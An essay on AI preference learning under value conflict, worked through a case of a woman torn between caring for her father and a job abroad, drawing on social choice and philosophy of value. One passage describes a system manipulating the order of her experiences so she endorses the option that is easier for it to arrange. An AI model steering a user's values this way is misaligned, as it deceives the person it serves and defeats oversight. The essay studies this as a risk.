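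With only two options, the Borda count favours the more frequent answer, but adding a third can change this. Suppose the second Ana also has a weaker offer abroad that scores 0 on care and 8 on vocation. In her first mood she ranks staying first, then the original post, then the weaker offer. In her second mood she ranks the original post first, then the weaker offer, then staying. The third option could instead be a worse version of staying that scores 9 on care and 0 on vocation, perhaps because she would live further from her father.

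| Options compared | Borda count of staying | Borda count of the post | Borda count of the third option | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, post | 60% | 40% | – | stay |
| Stay, post, weaker post | 60% | 70% | 20% | post |
| Stay, post, worse version of staying | 80% | 40% | 30% | stay |

In the middle row, Ana prefers staying to either post 60% of the time, yet the original post gets the highest score because she always chooses it over the weaker offer. Its fitted score is about 0.31 above that of staying, which predicts that she would choose it over staying 58% of the time. She actually does so 40% of the time. The option the system favours therefore depends on which inferior alternatives happened to be in the training data.

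Siththaranjan and colleagues also relate this to the scale problem by showing that the Borda count replaces each option's utility in each mood with its rank among the available options, then averages the ranks. Fitting a single score therefore does average over Ana's moods, but on a scale set by the other options in the data. When the variation is independent error of the same kind for every option, the resulting order agrees with average utility under mild conditions. Ana's variation is not independent, because whatever raises the value of going lowers the value of staying. The same researchers prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

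### Later work on the Borda result

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the result as evidence that every method of learning from preferences contains a voting rule, whether or not its designers intended one. It lists the defects of Borda's rule among the problems that reward training inherits. One defect is that the rule can fail to select an option that beats every other option head to head. Staying is such an option in the middle row above.

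A small change in data preparation can change the ranking rule. Developers often record only the majority answer for each pair before fitting the scores, which, according to Halpern and colleagues, ranks options by the number of pairwise contests they win. Staying wins both of its contests in the middle row, so the system would now favour staying, even though Ana's answers have not changed.

Near-duplicates such as the two posts are common in chatbot training, where many sampled answers make the same point in different words. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, proposed giving less weight to answers that have close neighbours. If each post counted half as much as staying, the original post would still lead, but by about 0.11 instead of 0.31. The guarantee for this method assumes that small differences between answers cause only small changes in how often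 people choose them. Ana's choices break this assumption because she always takes the better of the two posts, however small the difference.

Real reward models are more constrained than the Borda result assumes, because the same parameters determine the scores of all answers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. A model trained on Ana's comparisons could therefore, in principle, score the original post above the improved one, even though she never prefers the original.

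Methods that work directly with pairwise preferences avoid some of these problems, though not immediately. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proposes a system that repeatedly replaces its current answer with one that people tend to prefer. The paper shows that when preferences are close to fitting a single score, the first round gives nearly the same result as reward training with each answer's average preference as its reward. The same holds for a version of Nash learning. Most of the correction for preferences that do not fit a single score comes in the second round.

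Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of scores for each option, so that a designer can at least see that something is missing. They tested this on comparisons that mixed two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, without telling the model which goal applied. The share of variation explained by the answers themselves was 0.53 for the mixed data, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for the two goals separately. Under standard training, the model preferred a harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Choosing by the low end of each range reduced this to 13%.

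For Ana, this method would show that the values of staying and going both vary widely. But it treats the variation in each option as independent, so it would not capture that one value rises when the other falls. It would also predict that she sometimes prefers the original post to the improved one.

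## What the person would endorse on reflection

Averaging over Ana's moods includes the times when she is tired or misinformed. A designer could instead aim at what she would endorse after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through. That can differ from her most frequent answer. If she mostly says "stay" because nobody has told her that her father's illness is mild, she might choose to go once she knows.

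### Values as informed desires

Philosophers developed this idea to explain what is good for a person. People often want things that would not benefit them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. Sobel credits John Stuart Mill with inspiring the usual remedy, which is that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, that option is better for her.

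Later versions differ in how they improve the person. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed exposing her desires to the relevant facts, repeatedly and vividly, and counting as rational the ones that survive. Peter Railton asked in 1986 what a fully informed version of her would want her to want. He imagined a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. The traveller does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. His informed self would know this and would want him to want clear fluids instead.

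*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) discusses theories that define value by the favourable attitudes people would take under suitable conditions. Michael Smith uses such a theory to explain how moral judgments can seem both to express beliefs and to motivate people, when beliefs alone do not motivate. A belief about what you would want under better conditions has a built-in connection to desire. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith also expects a fully rational person's desires to fit together coherently.

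*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999; reprinted from that symposium) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which include the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Ana would have to picture, in equal detail, an ordinary Tuesday at her father's bedside and one in the new job.

These theories work well when a person lacks information, but learning the facts does not always end a conflict. Suppose Ana finds out how much her presence would help her father, and the care score for staying changes from 10 to s. Staying is then worth more whenever her weight on care exceeds 10/(10 + s). She says "stay" on 35% of occasions if s is 6 and on 80% if s is 15. The new fact settles her choice only if s is below 2.5 or above 23.3. Otherwise she still wavers, unless reflection also changes how she weighs her values.

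### Wanting and wanting to want

For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it. This adds a second step to the theory, because endorsing a desire is different from correcting it with better information. A smoker who knows everything about lung cancer may still crave cigarettes and wish he didn't. Someone else may be proud of an ambition she would lose if she knew what the job involved.

Harry Frankfurt built an account of the self on this second operation. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he describes an addict who craves a drug but does not want the craving to determine what he does. If Ana felt that way about her ambition, a system would have a reason to discount her "go" answers. But she may waver at this level too, wishing on some days that she were less ambitious and on others that she felt less guilty. Asking which of these wishes she wants to have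 only moves the problem up a level.

Frankfurt's solution, in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), is a decisive commitment, which he compares to finishing checking a sum. A person stops checking when she is confident that doing it again would give the same total, and she can stop questioning her desires when she is confident that more reflection wouldn't change her answer. A wholehearted person may still feel the opposing desire, but she has no doubt about which desire she sides with. An ambivalent person has a divided will, so whatever she does, she acts against part of it.

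The comparison with arithmetic assumes that checking again would give the same answer. But Ana might commit on Monday to staying and on Thursday to going, with complete confidence both times. A system would then learn from her wholeheartedness only how she feels on a given day, which it could already learn by asking her.

Other philosophers deny that ambivalence needs a cure. David Velleman's *Identification and Identity* (2002) argues that Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father, became ill because he tried to be wholehearted by repressing the hatred. Patricia Marino's *Ambivalence, Valuational Inconsistency, and the Divided Self* (2011) argues that it is not irrational to value things that cannot exist together. Ana's two values conflict only because her father and the post are in different countries. She could become wholehearted by convincing herself that her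 career never mattered, but a system that encouraged this would remove one of the values it was supposed to learn.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for using reflection in AI combines both operations. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that an extremely powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In one of his examples, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful system should recognise that, in the relevant sense, Fred wants box B.

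In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would exclude the killing from what Fred really wants, because it would horrify Fred if his hatred faded. This correction relies on the kind of person Fred wants to be, not on any fact about Steve that he is missing.

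Yudkowsky allowed that extrapolation may not give a clear answer. He used "spread" for how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" for how much a person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. The result has spread if reflective versions of Ana still split between staying and going, and muddle if she would regret either choice. Reflection can reduce spread. For example, someone who is unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person.

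When spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky's system leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down safely. When the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, it keeps their options open. For Ana, a system could ask the employer for another month. If the employer refuses, the offer still lapses on Friday, and the system cannot keep both options open.

The proposal also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose Ana had a third option that scored 2 on both care and vocation. It would be worth 2 however she weighted them, while the better of staying and going is always worth at least 5, so every reflective version of her would reject it, even if they disagreed about everything else. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* similarly limits the system to what most people, once extrapolated, would predictably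 want in common. Applied to one person, this gives a partial target that rules out bad options but may not choose between good ones.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers a more modest use of reflection, which is to align a system with a person's informed preferences. These are what she would want the system to do if she were rational and informed. Gabriel compares them with five other possible targets, which are her instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, interests and values. Informed preferences avoid some problems with observed behaviour, which can reflect addiction or missing information. But the system must then correct the preferences it observes, and it cannot learn how from the observations themselves. Gabriel adds that a rational and informed person could still want to harm herself or others.

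Ana's objective interests would not settle her choice either. Gabriel's list of what contributes to well-being includes social relationships and a sense of self-worth, and her two options could easily favour different items. He recommends principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection, but this addresses disagreement between people more than conflict within one person.

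### How reflection could end

We can treat reflection as a procedure that takes Ana's current weight on care and a series of facts, experiences and arguments, and outputs the weight she ends up with. Whether this gives a well-defined target depends on how the output varies with the inputs.

Suppose each round of reflection moves her weight halfway towards 0.6. If she starts at 0.3, she reaches 0.45 after one round and 0.525 after two, so she now says "stay". If she starts at 0.8, she says "stay" throughout. Every starting point eventually leads to "stay", and any earlier "go" answers were intermediate results. If reflection moved her towards 0.4 instead, she would say "go" after three rounds from any starting point, even though "stay" was her most frequent answer before she reflected. In both cases, there is exactly one reflective target.

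Suppose she reflects by trying out each life. A week with her father moves her weight halfway towards 0.9, and a week at the post moves it halfway towards 0.1. If she visits her father first, a starting weight of w becomes w/4 + 0.275, which is below 0.5 for every w in her range. If she visits the post first, it becomes w/4 + 0.475, which is above 0.5 for every w in her range. She has the same two experiences either way, but the more recent one determines which side of 0.5 she ends up on.

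Reflection could also reinforce whatever she already thinks. Suppose each round doubles the distance between her weight and 0.5, up to a limit of 0 or 1. Six rounds would take her from 0.51 to 1, or from 0.49 to 0. She ends up certain, but her answer depends on the day she began. Over many starting days, 60% of these reflections end in "stay" and 40% in "go", the same split as before.

| How she reflects | Starting at 0.3 | Starting at 0.8 | Answer |
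|---|---|---|---|
| Each round moves her halfway to 0.6 | approaches 0.6 | approaches 0.6 | stay |
| A week with her father, then a week at the post | 0.35 | 0.475 | go |
| A week at the post, then a week with her father | 0.55 | 0.675 | stay |
| Each round doubles her lean | 0 | 1 | depends on the start |
| The two weeks alternate indefinitely | 0.63 and 0.37 in turn | 0.63 and 0.37 in turn | never settles |

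In the last row, she says "stay" after every week with her father and "go" after every week at the post, however long she continues. If she instead learns to give all the weeks equal importance, her weight approaches 0.5, where the slightest improvement to either option would tip her choice. So whether her reflection settles can depend on how she combines her experiences.

Averaging the results of the two possible orders removes the effect of order, but it also cancels the effect of everything she learned. The average is w/4 + 0.375, which is above 0.5 exactly when w is, so she ends up with the answer she started with.

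In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) describes lack of convergence as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. If a value is whatever draws a certain response from us, the theory must explain what happens when our responses differ. The same problem arises within one person when Ana's possible reflective selves respond differently.

### Who chooses the procedure

A designer has to decide which kind of reflection counts. The designer could specify it without consulting Ana, for example by requiring her to be fully informed and calm. But requiring calm already favours some values over others. Once calm, Ana may underrate the urgency she feels when her father calls at night, and no fact about the world shows that her calm judgment is the accurate one.

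The designer could instead use whatever method Ana trusts. She may be torn about that as well, trusting her feelings when she thinks about her father and a list of pros and cons when she thinks about work. Asking which method Ana would choose on reflection is circular, because the designer already needs a method to work out what she would choose on reflection.

Checking whether Ana approves of the method afterwards would not help much, because she would also approve of successful brainwashing. When reflection reinforces her starting lean, she can be grateful for the process whether it led her to 1 or to 0.

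The choice of procedure matters more if the system can influence it. The essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a survey of Americans in 1950. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be able to report freely from the Soviet Union. When they reversed the order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. The essay suggests that most people had loose attachments to both press freedom and their country, and that the first question brought one of these to mind. On this view, it makes no sense to ask which answers showed their true values.

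The essay then argues that if circumstances determine people's values, a sufficiently capable system can manipulate those values by controlling the circumstances. A system that books Ana's travel decides whether she visits her father or the post first. If it is rewarded for finishing tasks with little work, and moving abroad is easier to arrange than home care, it has an incentive to schedule the visit to the post last. Ana would then sincerely endorse going, and the system would have done what she values, as the target defines it.

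A designer could prevent this by accepting an answer only if both orders lead to it. That safeguard is sensible, but it leaves this version of Ana with no reflective answer. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* accepts that such cases will have several safe resolutions and that choosing among them is not value-free. For example, whether drunken behaviour reveals someone's true values depends on whether the person wants it to, and people usually decide that when they are sober.

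### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch questions whether people who think desires create value have any reason to look beyond actual desires. Sobel explains the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. We replace a watch's battery because the correct time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Similarly, if Ana's desires make an option good for her, it is unclear why her actual desires need correcting. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealise because actual desires give implausible answers, and he regards that as ad hoc. He concedes that the objection is weaker against a theory that openly revises our ordinary idea of value.

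Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of an option is not really a desire for that option. He compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleanses the person's palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time, and varies the order. These steps only help her find out what each flavour is really like, and they don't require the tester to know in advance which one should win.

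This is a convincing reason to give Ana accurate information and a vivid sense of both lives, but it does not justify everything that theories of reflection add. Once she knows what staying and going would be like, any remaining conflict is not a mistake about either option, so requiring her to become coherent or wholehearted would need a separate defence. A designer who kept adding requirements until Ana gave a single answer would be choosing the procedure for its result, which is what Enoch suspected.

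The comparison also fails for order effects. Varying the order of ice creams works because toothpaste or a previous flavour temporarily distorts the taste. A week with her father may change what Ana cares about, and it is unclear whether that change is a distortion or what reflection is meant to produce.

### A judge who has lived both lives

It may even be impossible for one person to picture both options accurately. Norlin (1995) reviews an objection by the philosopher Connie Rosati that an ideal adviser might not care about the same things as the person it advises. For example, an adviser needs empathy to understand how a person's tactless remarks hurt her friends, but if she has no empathy, its advice may mean nothing to her. An adviser that felt everything Ana's father felt might urge Ana to stay for reasons that would not move her.

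Rosati also objects that very different lives are hard to compare because appreciating each one takes a different kind of person. An adviser that could fully appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of indifference to them might have no stable personality from which to prefer one. Sobel had raised a similar problem in 1994. Someone who has had many first kisses in order to compare them can no longer experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anyone. Likewise, Ana cannot live ten years as her father's carer and ten years abroad without the first decade changing how she experiences the second.

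Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but doubts she has shown that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories in which the adviser knows everything about the options. A theory that required only as much knowledge as the person is capable of having might avoid them. That standard seems right for Ana, who can talk to her father's doctor and her future colleagues and spend some time in each place. A system could also help her meet it. But someone has to decide how long the visits last and which comes first, and those details can change her answer.

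### Reconsidering inconsistent choices

Economists have tested a simple form of reflection by showing people where their choices conflict and letting them reconsider. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. The rules included standard axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity. Participants then chose between lotteries, and the researchers pointed out any choices that broke a rule the participant had selected. Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them.

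In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used a similar method with 596 Cornell University students. The students made hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement, and the researchers then showed them which choices were inconsistent with expected utility theory. On average, the reconsidered choices were more consistent with every axiom except one related to regret.

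These results support reflection as a way to correct slips. They give much less support for using it to resolve conflicts of value, because a person can see that her preferences are inconsistent without knowing which one to change. If she picks a lottery that pays 98 tokens over one that pays 103, the only sensible correction is to switch to the second. But suppose Ana prefers staying to the job in the capital, the capital to the post, and the post to staying. She can remove the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences, and each reversal puts a different option at the top.

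The same applies with two options. If a system reminds Ana that she said "stay" on Monday and "go" on Thursday, she can become consistent by withdrawing either answer. If she is still in Thursday's mood, she will probably withdraw Monday's. She may also change an answer to appear consistent after being told that she contradicted herself. An experiment on conflicts of value would need to have people think through the same dilemma in different orders and from different starting moods, then check whether they reached the same answer.

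### Conflicts that survive reflection

Reflection might also fail to remove a conflict because both of the conflicting judgments are true. Queloz, in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, contrasts values with geography. Someone who believes both that Paris is west of Prague and that Prague is west of Paris has made a mistake, and finding the contradiction helps her correct it. Values may not fit together the way geographical facts do. It can be true that Ana ought to stay because of her father and also that she ought to go because of her work. Discovering that she cannot do both does not show that either judgment is wrong.

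Queloz, drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, explains that the value Ana overrules remains as regret. It may lead her to make amends, perhaps by calling her father every evening. In Yudkowsky's proposal, predictable regret is a warning sign. But if Ana would regret both staying and going, a system that treated regret as evidence of error would count either choice as a mistake.

People who define value by ideal conditions can accept all of this. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, notes that Lewis took seriously the possibility of genuine moral dilemmas with no right answer overall. Lewis thought even an omnipotent being would face conflicts of value. His theory can therefore allow that Ana might be fully acquainted with both options and value both, while nothing determines which matters more. On reflection, she would then endorse each value separately but not a choice between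 them.

Queloz also argues that only the person who has to act can judge which value is more important to her. Even if an AI system told Ana which option all the relevant considerations supported, she would still have to ask whether she should take it. A system might still be able to predict her judgment, just as old friends often predict each other's decisions correctly. But Queloz allows that what matters most to a person may become determinate only as she deliberates. If so, there is no answer for the system to learn before Ana has deliberated.

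Ana herself cannot avoid the decision by appealing to her ideal self. Suppose she has visited both places, learned everything relevant and thought carefully, and then asks what she values more. According to the theory, the answer is whatever she would affirm under those conditions. She already meets them, so she still has to decide.

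## Whether an unsettled preference is vague, incomparable or on a par

If Ana is still torn after reflection, a system could treat her preference as indeterminate and stop trying to find which option she prefers. But philosophers disagree about how to understand such cases, and their accounts differ on what a system would have left to learn. John Broome and Ruth Chang, two of the main opponents, restate their positions in Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022). Most of this literature asks which of two options is better, which in Ana's case we can take to mean better by her own values.

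### Four accounts of the same hesitation

Epistemicists believe that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can find. For instance, they think there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. On this view, one weight on care would be correct for Ana, so her options would have a definite ranking even if she could never discover it. Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, argues that knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose the correct weight is 0.52. If it had been 0.49, Ana would have thought and said much the same things, so even a correct belief that staying is better would be a lucky guess.

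If epistemicists are right, a system should keep looking for the correct weight, or at least estimate how likely each candidate is. Ana's choices cannot reveal that weight, since they fit 0.45 as well as 0.55. Chang also finds the view hard to believe, because it implies that for any two very different careers, there is a precise truth about whether one more dollar of salary would make one better than the other.

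Other philosophers think there is no single correct weight to discover. According to semantic indeterminacy, the word "better" is too imprecise to determine one. Its defenders often use supervaluation, a method that Kit Fine applied to vagueness in 1975. A weighting of Ana's values is admissible if it is consistent with everything about her. A claim is definitely true if it is true on every admissible weighting, definitely false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. Suppose that every weight from 0.3 to 0.8 is admissible.

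| Claim about Ana's values | True when her weight on care is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The improved post is better than the original | anything in the range | definitely true |
| Staying is better than the original post | above 0.5 | indeterminate |
| Staying and the original post are equally good | exactly 0.5 | indeterminate |
| One of the two is better, or they are equally good | anything in the range | definitely true |
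| The original post is better than the improved one | nothing in the range | definitely false |

The fourth row looks odd because one of the three relations definitely holds, but no particular one of them definitely does. Supervaluationists also disagree about whether an indeterminate claim can be true. Williams, in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, describes a version in which "staying is better" is either true or false, but nothing settles which. This differs from epistemicism, which holds that there is a settled fact and Ana is ignorant of it.

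Under semantic indeterminacy, a system should learn which weightings are admissible. Ana's choice frequencies are an imperfect guide to this. A weight of 0.3 may be inadmissible if she uses it only when she is exhausted, and a weight she has never acted on may be admissible. How often she uses each admissible weight does not matter. Even if she used weights above 0.5 on 99% of days, it would still be indeterminate whether staying is better, as long as some weight below 0.5 was admissible.

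A third group of philosophers, including Joseph Raz, think that options like Ana's can be incomparable. If they are, it is false that staying is better, false that going is better, and false that the two are equally good. The system would have to learn that Ana's ranking has a gap, and no further evidence about her would fill it.

Chang agrees that all three claims are false but denies that the options are incomparable. She thinks they stand in a fourth relation, parity. Two careers on a par differ in value, but the difference does not favour either one. She compares this with statistical and forensic evidence in a trial, which may differ in kind but be similar in strength.

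| Account | "Staying is better than going" | What a system could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | true or false, but nobody can know which | the hidden weight, or probabilities for it |
| Semantic indeterminacy | indeterminate | the admissible weightings and what they agree on |
| Incomparability | false | which pairs of options have no ranking |
| Parity | false | which pairs are on a par, and any commitments Ana makes |

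All four accounts can explain why Ana fails the small-improvement test, so her answers to it cannot show which account is right.

### Broome's collapsing argument

Broome argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability or parity. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* sets out the argument by comparing a job in philosophy with banking jobs at different salaries. We can likewise compare staying with posts abroad whose vocation scores run from very low to very high.

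1. Some posts are definitely worse for Ana than staying, and some are definitely better.
2. Assume that the posts in between are incomparable with staying, so that it is false that either option is better and false that they are equally good.
3. This zone has vague edges. For some post near the top, perhaps one with a vocation score of 40, it is indeterminate whether the post is better than staying or incomparable with it.
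4. It is false that staying is better than this post, because staying is not better in either case.
5. The collapsing principle applies to any two options x and y. If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.
6. It follows that the post is better than staying, which contradicts the claim that this was indeterminate.

Broome thinks the edges are obviously vague, since hardly anyone believes that an exact vocation score separates the better posts from the rest. He therefore rejects the zone of incomparability. The argument works equally well against parity, because Chang also holds that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are all false in the middle of the range.

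The collapsing principle is the controversial premise. Broome finds it attractive because it is false that staying is better but not false that the post is better, and this difference seems enough to make the post better.

Garcia and Werkmäster (2024) note that critics tend to use two kinds of borderline case. It can be unclear whether a property matters to the comparison, or whether one of the things compared has that property.

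Erik Carlson's *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) challenges the collapsing principle with a case in which it is unclear whether a skill is relevant to the comparison. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric. It may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. If so, Beth is definitely not better than Alf, but it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. The collapsing principle, however, implies that Alf is definitely better. Broome replied that the example assumes the kind of indeterminacy that the principle excludes. Cristian Constantinescu suggested limiting the principle to comparisons in which it is clear what matters.

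Elson's counterexamples avoid both replies by using a property that clearly matters. He calls one set "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Set A contains ten tall men, B contains ten tall men and one borderline case, and C contains eleven tall men. A is definitely not settaller than B, but B might be settaller than A, so the collapsing principle makes B settaller, which means the borderline man is tall. But the same reasoning about B and C implies that he is not tall. A defender of the principle would have to deny that borderline cases exist, but Broome needs them to explain why choices like Ana's are hard.

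Elson also gives a more natural example. A traveller prefers large countries to others but does not otherwise care about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case, and the three are equally attractive in every other way. The collapsing principle implies both that France is better than Ireland, which requires France to be large, and that China is better than France, which requires France not to be large.

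In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) argues that neither example produces a contradiction. "Settaller" compares numbers of men, and there is no property of being "settall" that comes in degrees, so a principle about comparatives like "taller" does not apply to it. In the holiday example, France could be better than Ireland just because it is borderline large. Broome sides with Elson on the holiday example. On any precise definition of "large" that excludes France, the two are equally good, so France is definitely better only if every admissible definition makes it large.

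Gustafsson still rejects the principle because of a simpler case. Two would-be cavaliers are identical, except that one has a full head of hair and the other is borderline bald. If baldness makes someone a worse cavalier, the borderline bald man is definitely not better, but it should be indeterminate whether the man with a full head of hair is better.

These examples persuaded Broome that the principle is not always true, though he still thinks it may hold in ordinary cases. Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, proposed a weaker version, which concludes only that x is either better than y or equally good. The holiday example does not refute that version, which would still exclude incomparability, but Broome sees no independent reason to accept it. *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015) defends the original principle against most objections but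 concludes that, without a better argument for the principle, the debate is close to a stalemate.

The collapsing principle could easily fail in Ana's own decision. Suppose a second employer offers the same post with a grander job title, and nothing settles whether a title is part of what she values in her vocation. The second offer is definitely not worse than the first, but whether it is better is indeterminate. The principle is therefore too weak a basis for deciding what a system should learn about her.

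### Degrees of support, and vagueness combined with incomparability

Broome's more recent argument is about gradation. Neither the original post nor one with a vocation score of 20 is definitely better than staying, but the second seems to have a stronger claim to be better. Supervaluation explains this well. The original post is better than staying when Ana's weight on care is below 0.5, and the second is better when her weight is below about 0.67, so the second is better on every weighting where the original is, and on others too. If both posts are incomparable with staying, they have the same standing against it, and a defender of incomparability needs some other explanation of the difference.

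Chang objects that options do not always form a scale like this. A small change can introduce a new consideration, or make an option worse because of how its parts fit together. For example, if the vocation score rises because Ana becomes a manager, she may lose the part of the work that she trained for. This objection limits Broome's argument, but it does not explain the gradation among posts that do form a scale.

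Rabinowicz shows that vagueness and incomparability can exist together. His model defines value in terms of fitting attitudes. When someone compares two options, she can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no settled attitude. One option is better if preferring it is the only permissible attitude. The two are on a par if preferring either one is permissible, and incomparable if having no settled attitude is the only permissible response. At least one of the four attitudes must be permissible, so there are 2⁴ − 1, or 15, possible combinations of permissible attitudes.

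In this model, a comparison can be vague when it is unsettled which preferences are permissible. Suppose that Ana may use any weight from 0.3 up to an unsettled limit between 0.78 and 0.82. A post with a vocation score of 40 is worse than staying only if her weight is above 0.8. If the limit is 0.78, the post comes out ahead on every permissible weight, so it is better than staying. If the limit is 0.82, staying comes out ahead on some permissible weights, so the two are on a par. It is therefore indeterminate whether this post is better than staying or on a par with it, while the original post is definitely on a par with staying.

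The collapsing principle forbids this situation, but the model describes it without contradiction. Broome therefore cannot rule it out by logic alone, although the model does not prove that anyone's values have this structure.

Broome and Rabinowicz could use the same range of weights for Ana and mean different things by it. For Broome, the weights are alternative ways of making one vague ranking precise. If Ana acts on a weight of 0.6, it may be indeterminate whether she chose the better option. For Rabinowicz, Ana may permissibly use any weight in the range, so acting on 0.6 is definitely acceptable. A system could store the range as the same two numbers in both cases, but it would need to know which interpretation applies before describing one of her choices as a possible mistake.

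### Chang's chaining argument for parity

Chang needs to show that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Her chaining argument compares the creativity of Mozart, Michelangelo and a terrible sculptor she calls Talentlessi. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) reconstructs the argument in detail. The main steps are as follows.

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
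2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative.
3. A series of small improvements, each in a single respect, leads from Talentlessi to a sculptor as good as Michelangelo.
4. A small improvement in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one.
5. Mozart is therefore comparable with Michelangelo, and since none of the usual relations holds between them, some fourth relation must.

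We can build the same chain for Ana by starting with a post that has a vocation score of 1 and is worse than staying at every weight in her range. Raising the score by 0.2 at a time produces the original post after 45 steps. It is hard to believe that one of those steps turns a post that is comparable with staying into one that is not.

Elson replies that this is also how people reason in a sorites, the paradox of the heap. A person with £1 is not rich, and one more pound cannot make someone rich, so a person with £1 million is not rich. Each step seems plausible because "rich" has no exact boundary. Mathematical induction has the same form and is not a fallacy, but its terms are precise.

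Chang anticipated this objection and argued that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative". Elson points out that this rules out only one source of vagueness. Mozart and Michelangelo might be definitely incomparable even though the boundary between comparable and incomparable pairs is vague. We would then expect each small step to look harmless, as it does with money, even though the whole chain leads from comparable to incomparable pairs.

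Elson concludes that the chaining argument fails whether or not the zone has sharp edges. If it does, a sharp edge directly contradicts the claim that small steps never matter, so the chain adds nothing.

In her chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, Chang answers that "comparable" cannot be vague unless "better", "worse" or another of the relations is vague too. But this condition is easy to meet. For Ana, "worse than staying" becomes vague at a vocation score of about 4.3, where comparability would begin to fail. Chang also says she applies the principle about small differences only to certain pairs, including Mozart and Michelangelo, and asks readers to judge those cases for themselves.

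Elson does not claim to have shown that parity is false. We know the reasoning about money is wrong because a person with £1 million is obviously rich, but it is not obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Chang needs a different argument for parity, and her best one is about what happens after a person chooses.

### Williams's reduction of conflict to indeterminacy

The case for vagueness does not have to rest on the collapsing principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these comparisons without it. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, develops such an explanation in detail. If two values give an option the scores x and y, its overall value is

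Ax + (1 − A)y

where A is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the rate of exchange between the two values. Ignoring either value completely would be wrong, so A is definitely not 0 or 1. But inside some narrower range, no fact fixes A. Ana's scores already have this form, with A as her weight on care.

In Williams's example, a person has a box of goods to donate. An arts charity would produce 20 units of artistic good, and a homelessness charity would produce 25 units of relief from suffering. The weight on the arts, A, lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

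| Weight on the arts | Arts charity | Homelessness charity | Arts charity with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 10 | 13 |

The two donations are equally good when A is about 0.56. The range includes values on both sides of that point, so it is indeterminate which donation is better. The bonus moves the point where they are equal, but that point stays within the range. Williams can therefore use only an ordinary weighted average to explain why small improvements fail to settle a hard choice.

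Chang thinks vagueness cannot explain why a hard choice still perplexes people after they have picked an answer. She imagines Jack, who has to sort people into bald and not bald. Herbert is a borderline case, so Jack puts him in one group arbitrarily, and nothing is left to resolve. But if Ana arbitrarily declared that staying was better, she would not have settled how her two options compare. Chang calls what is left open a "resolutional remainder".

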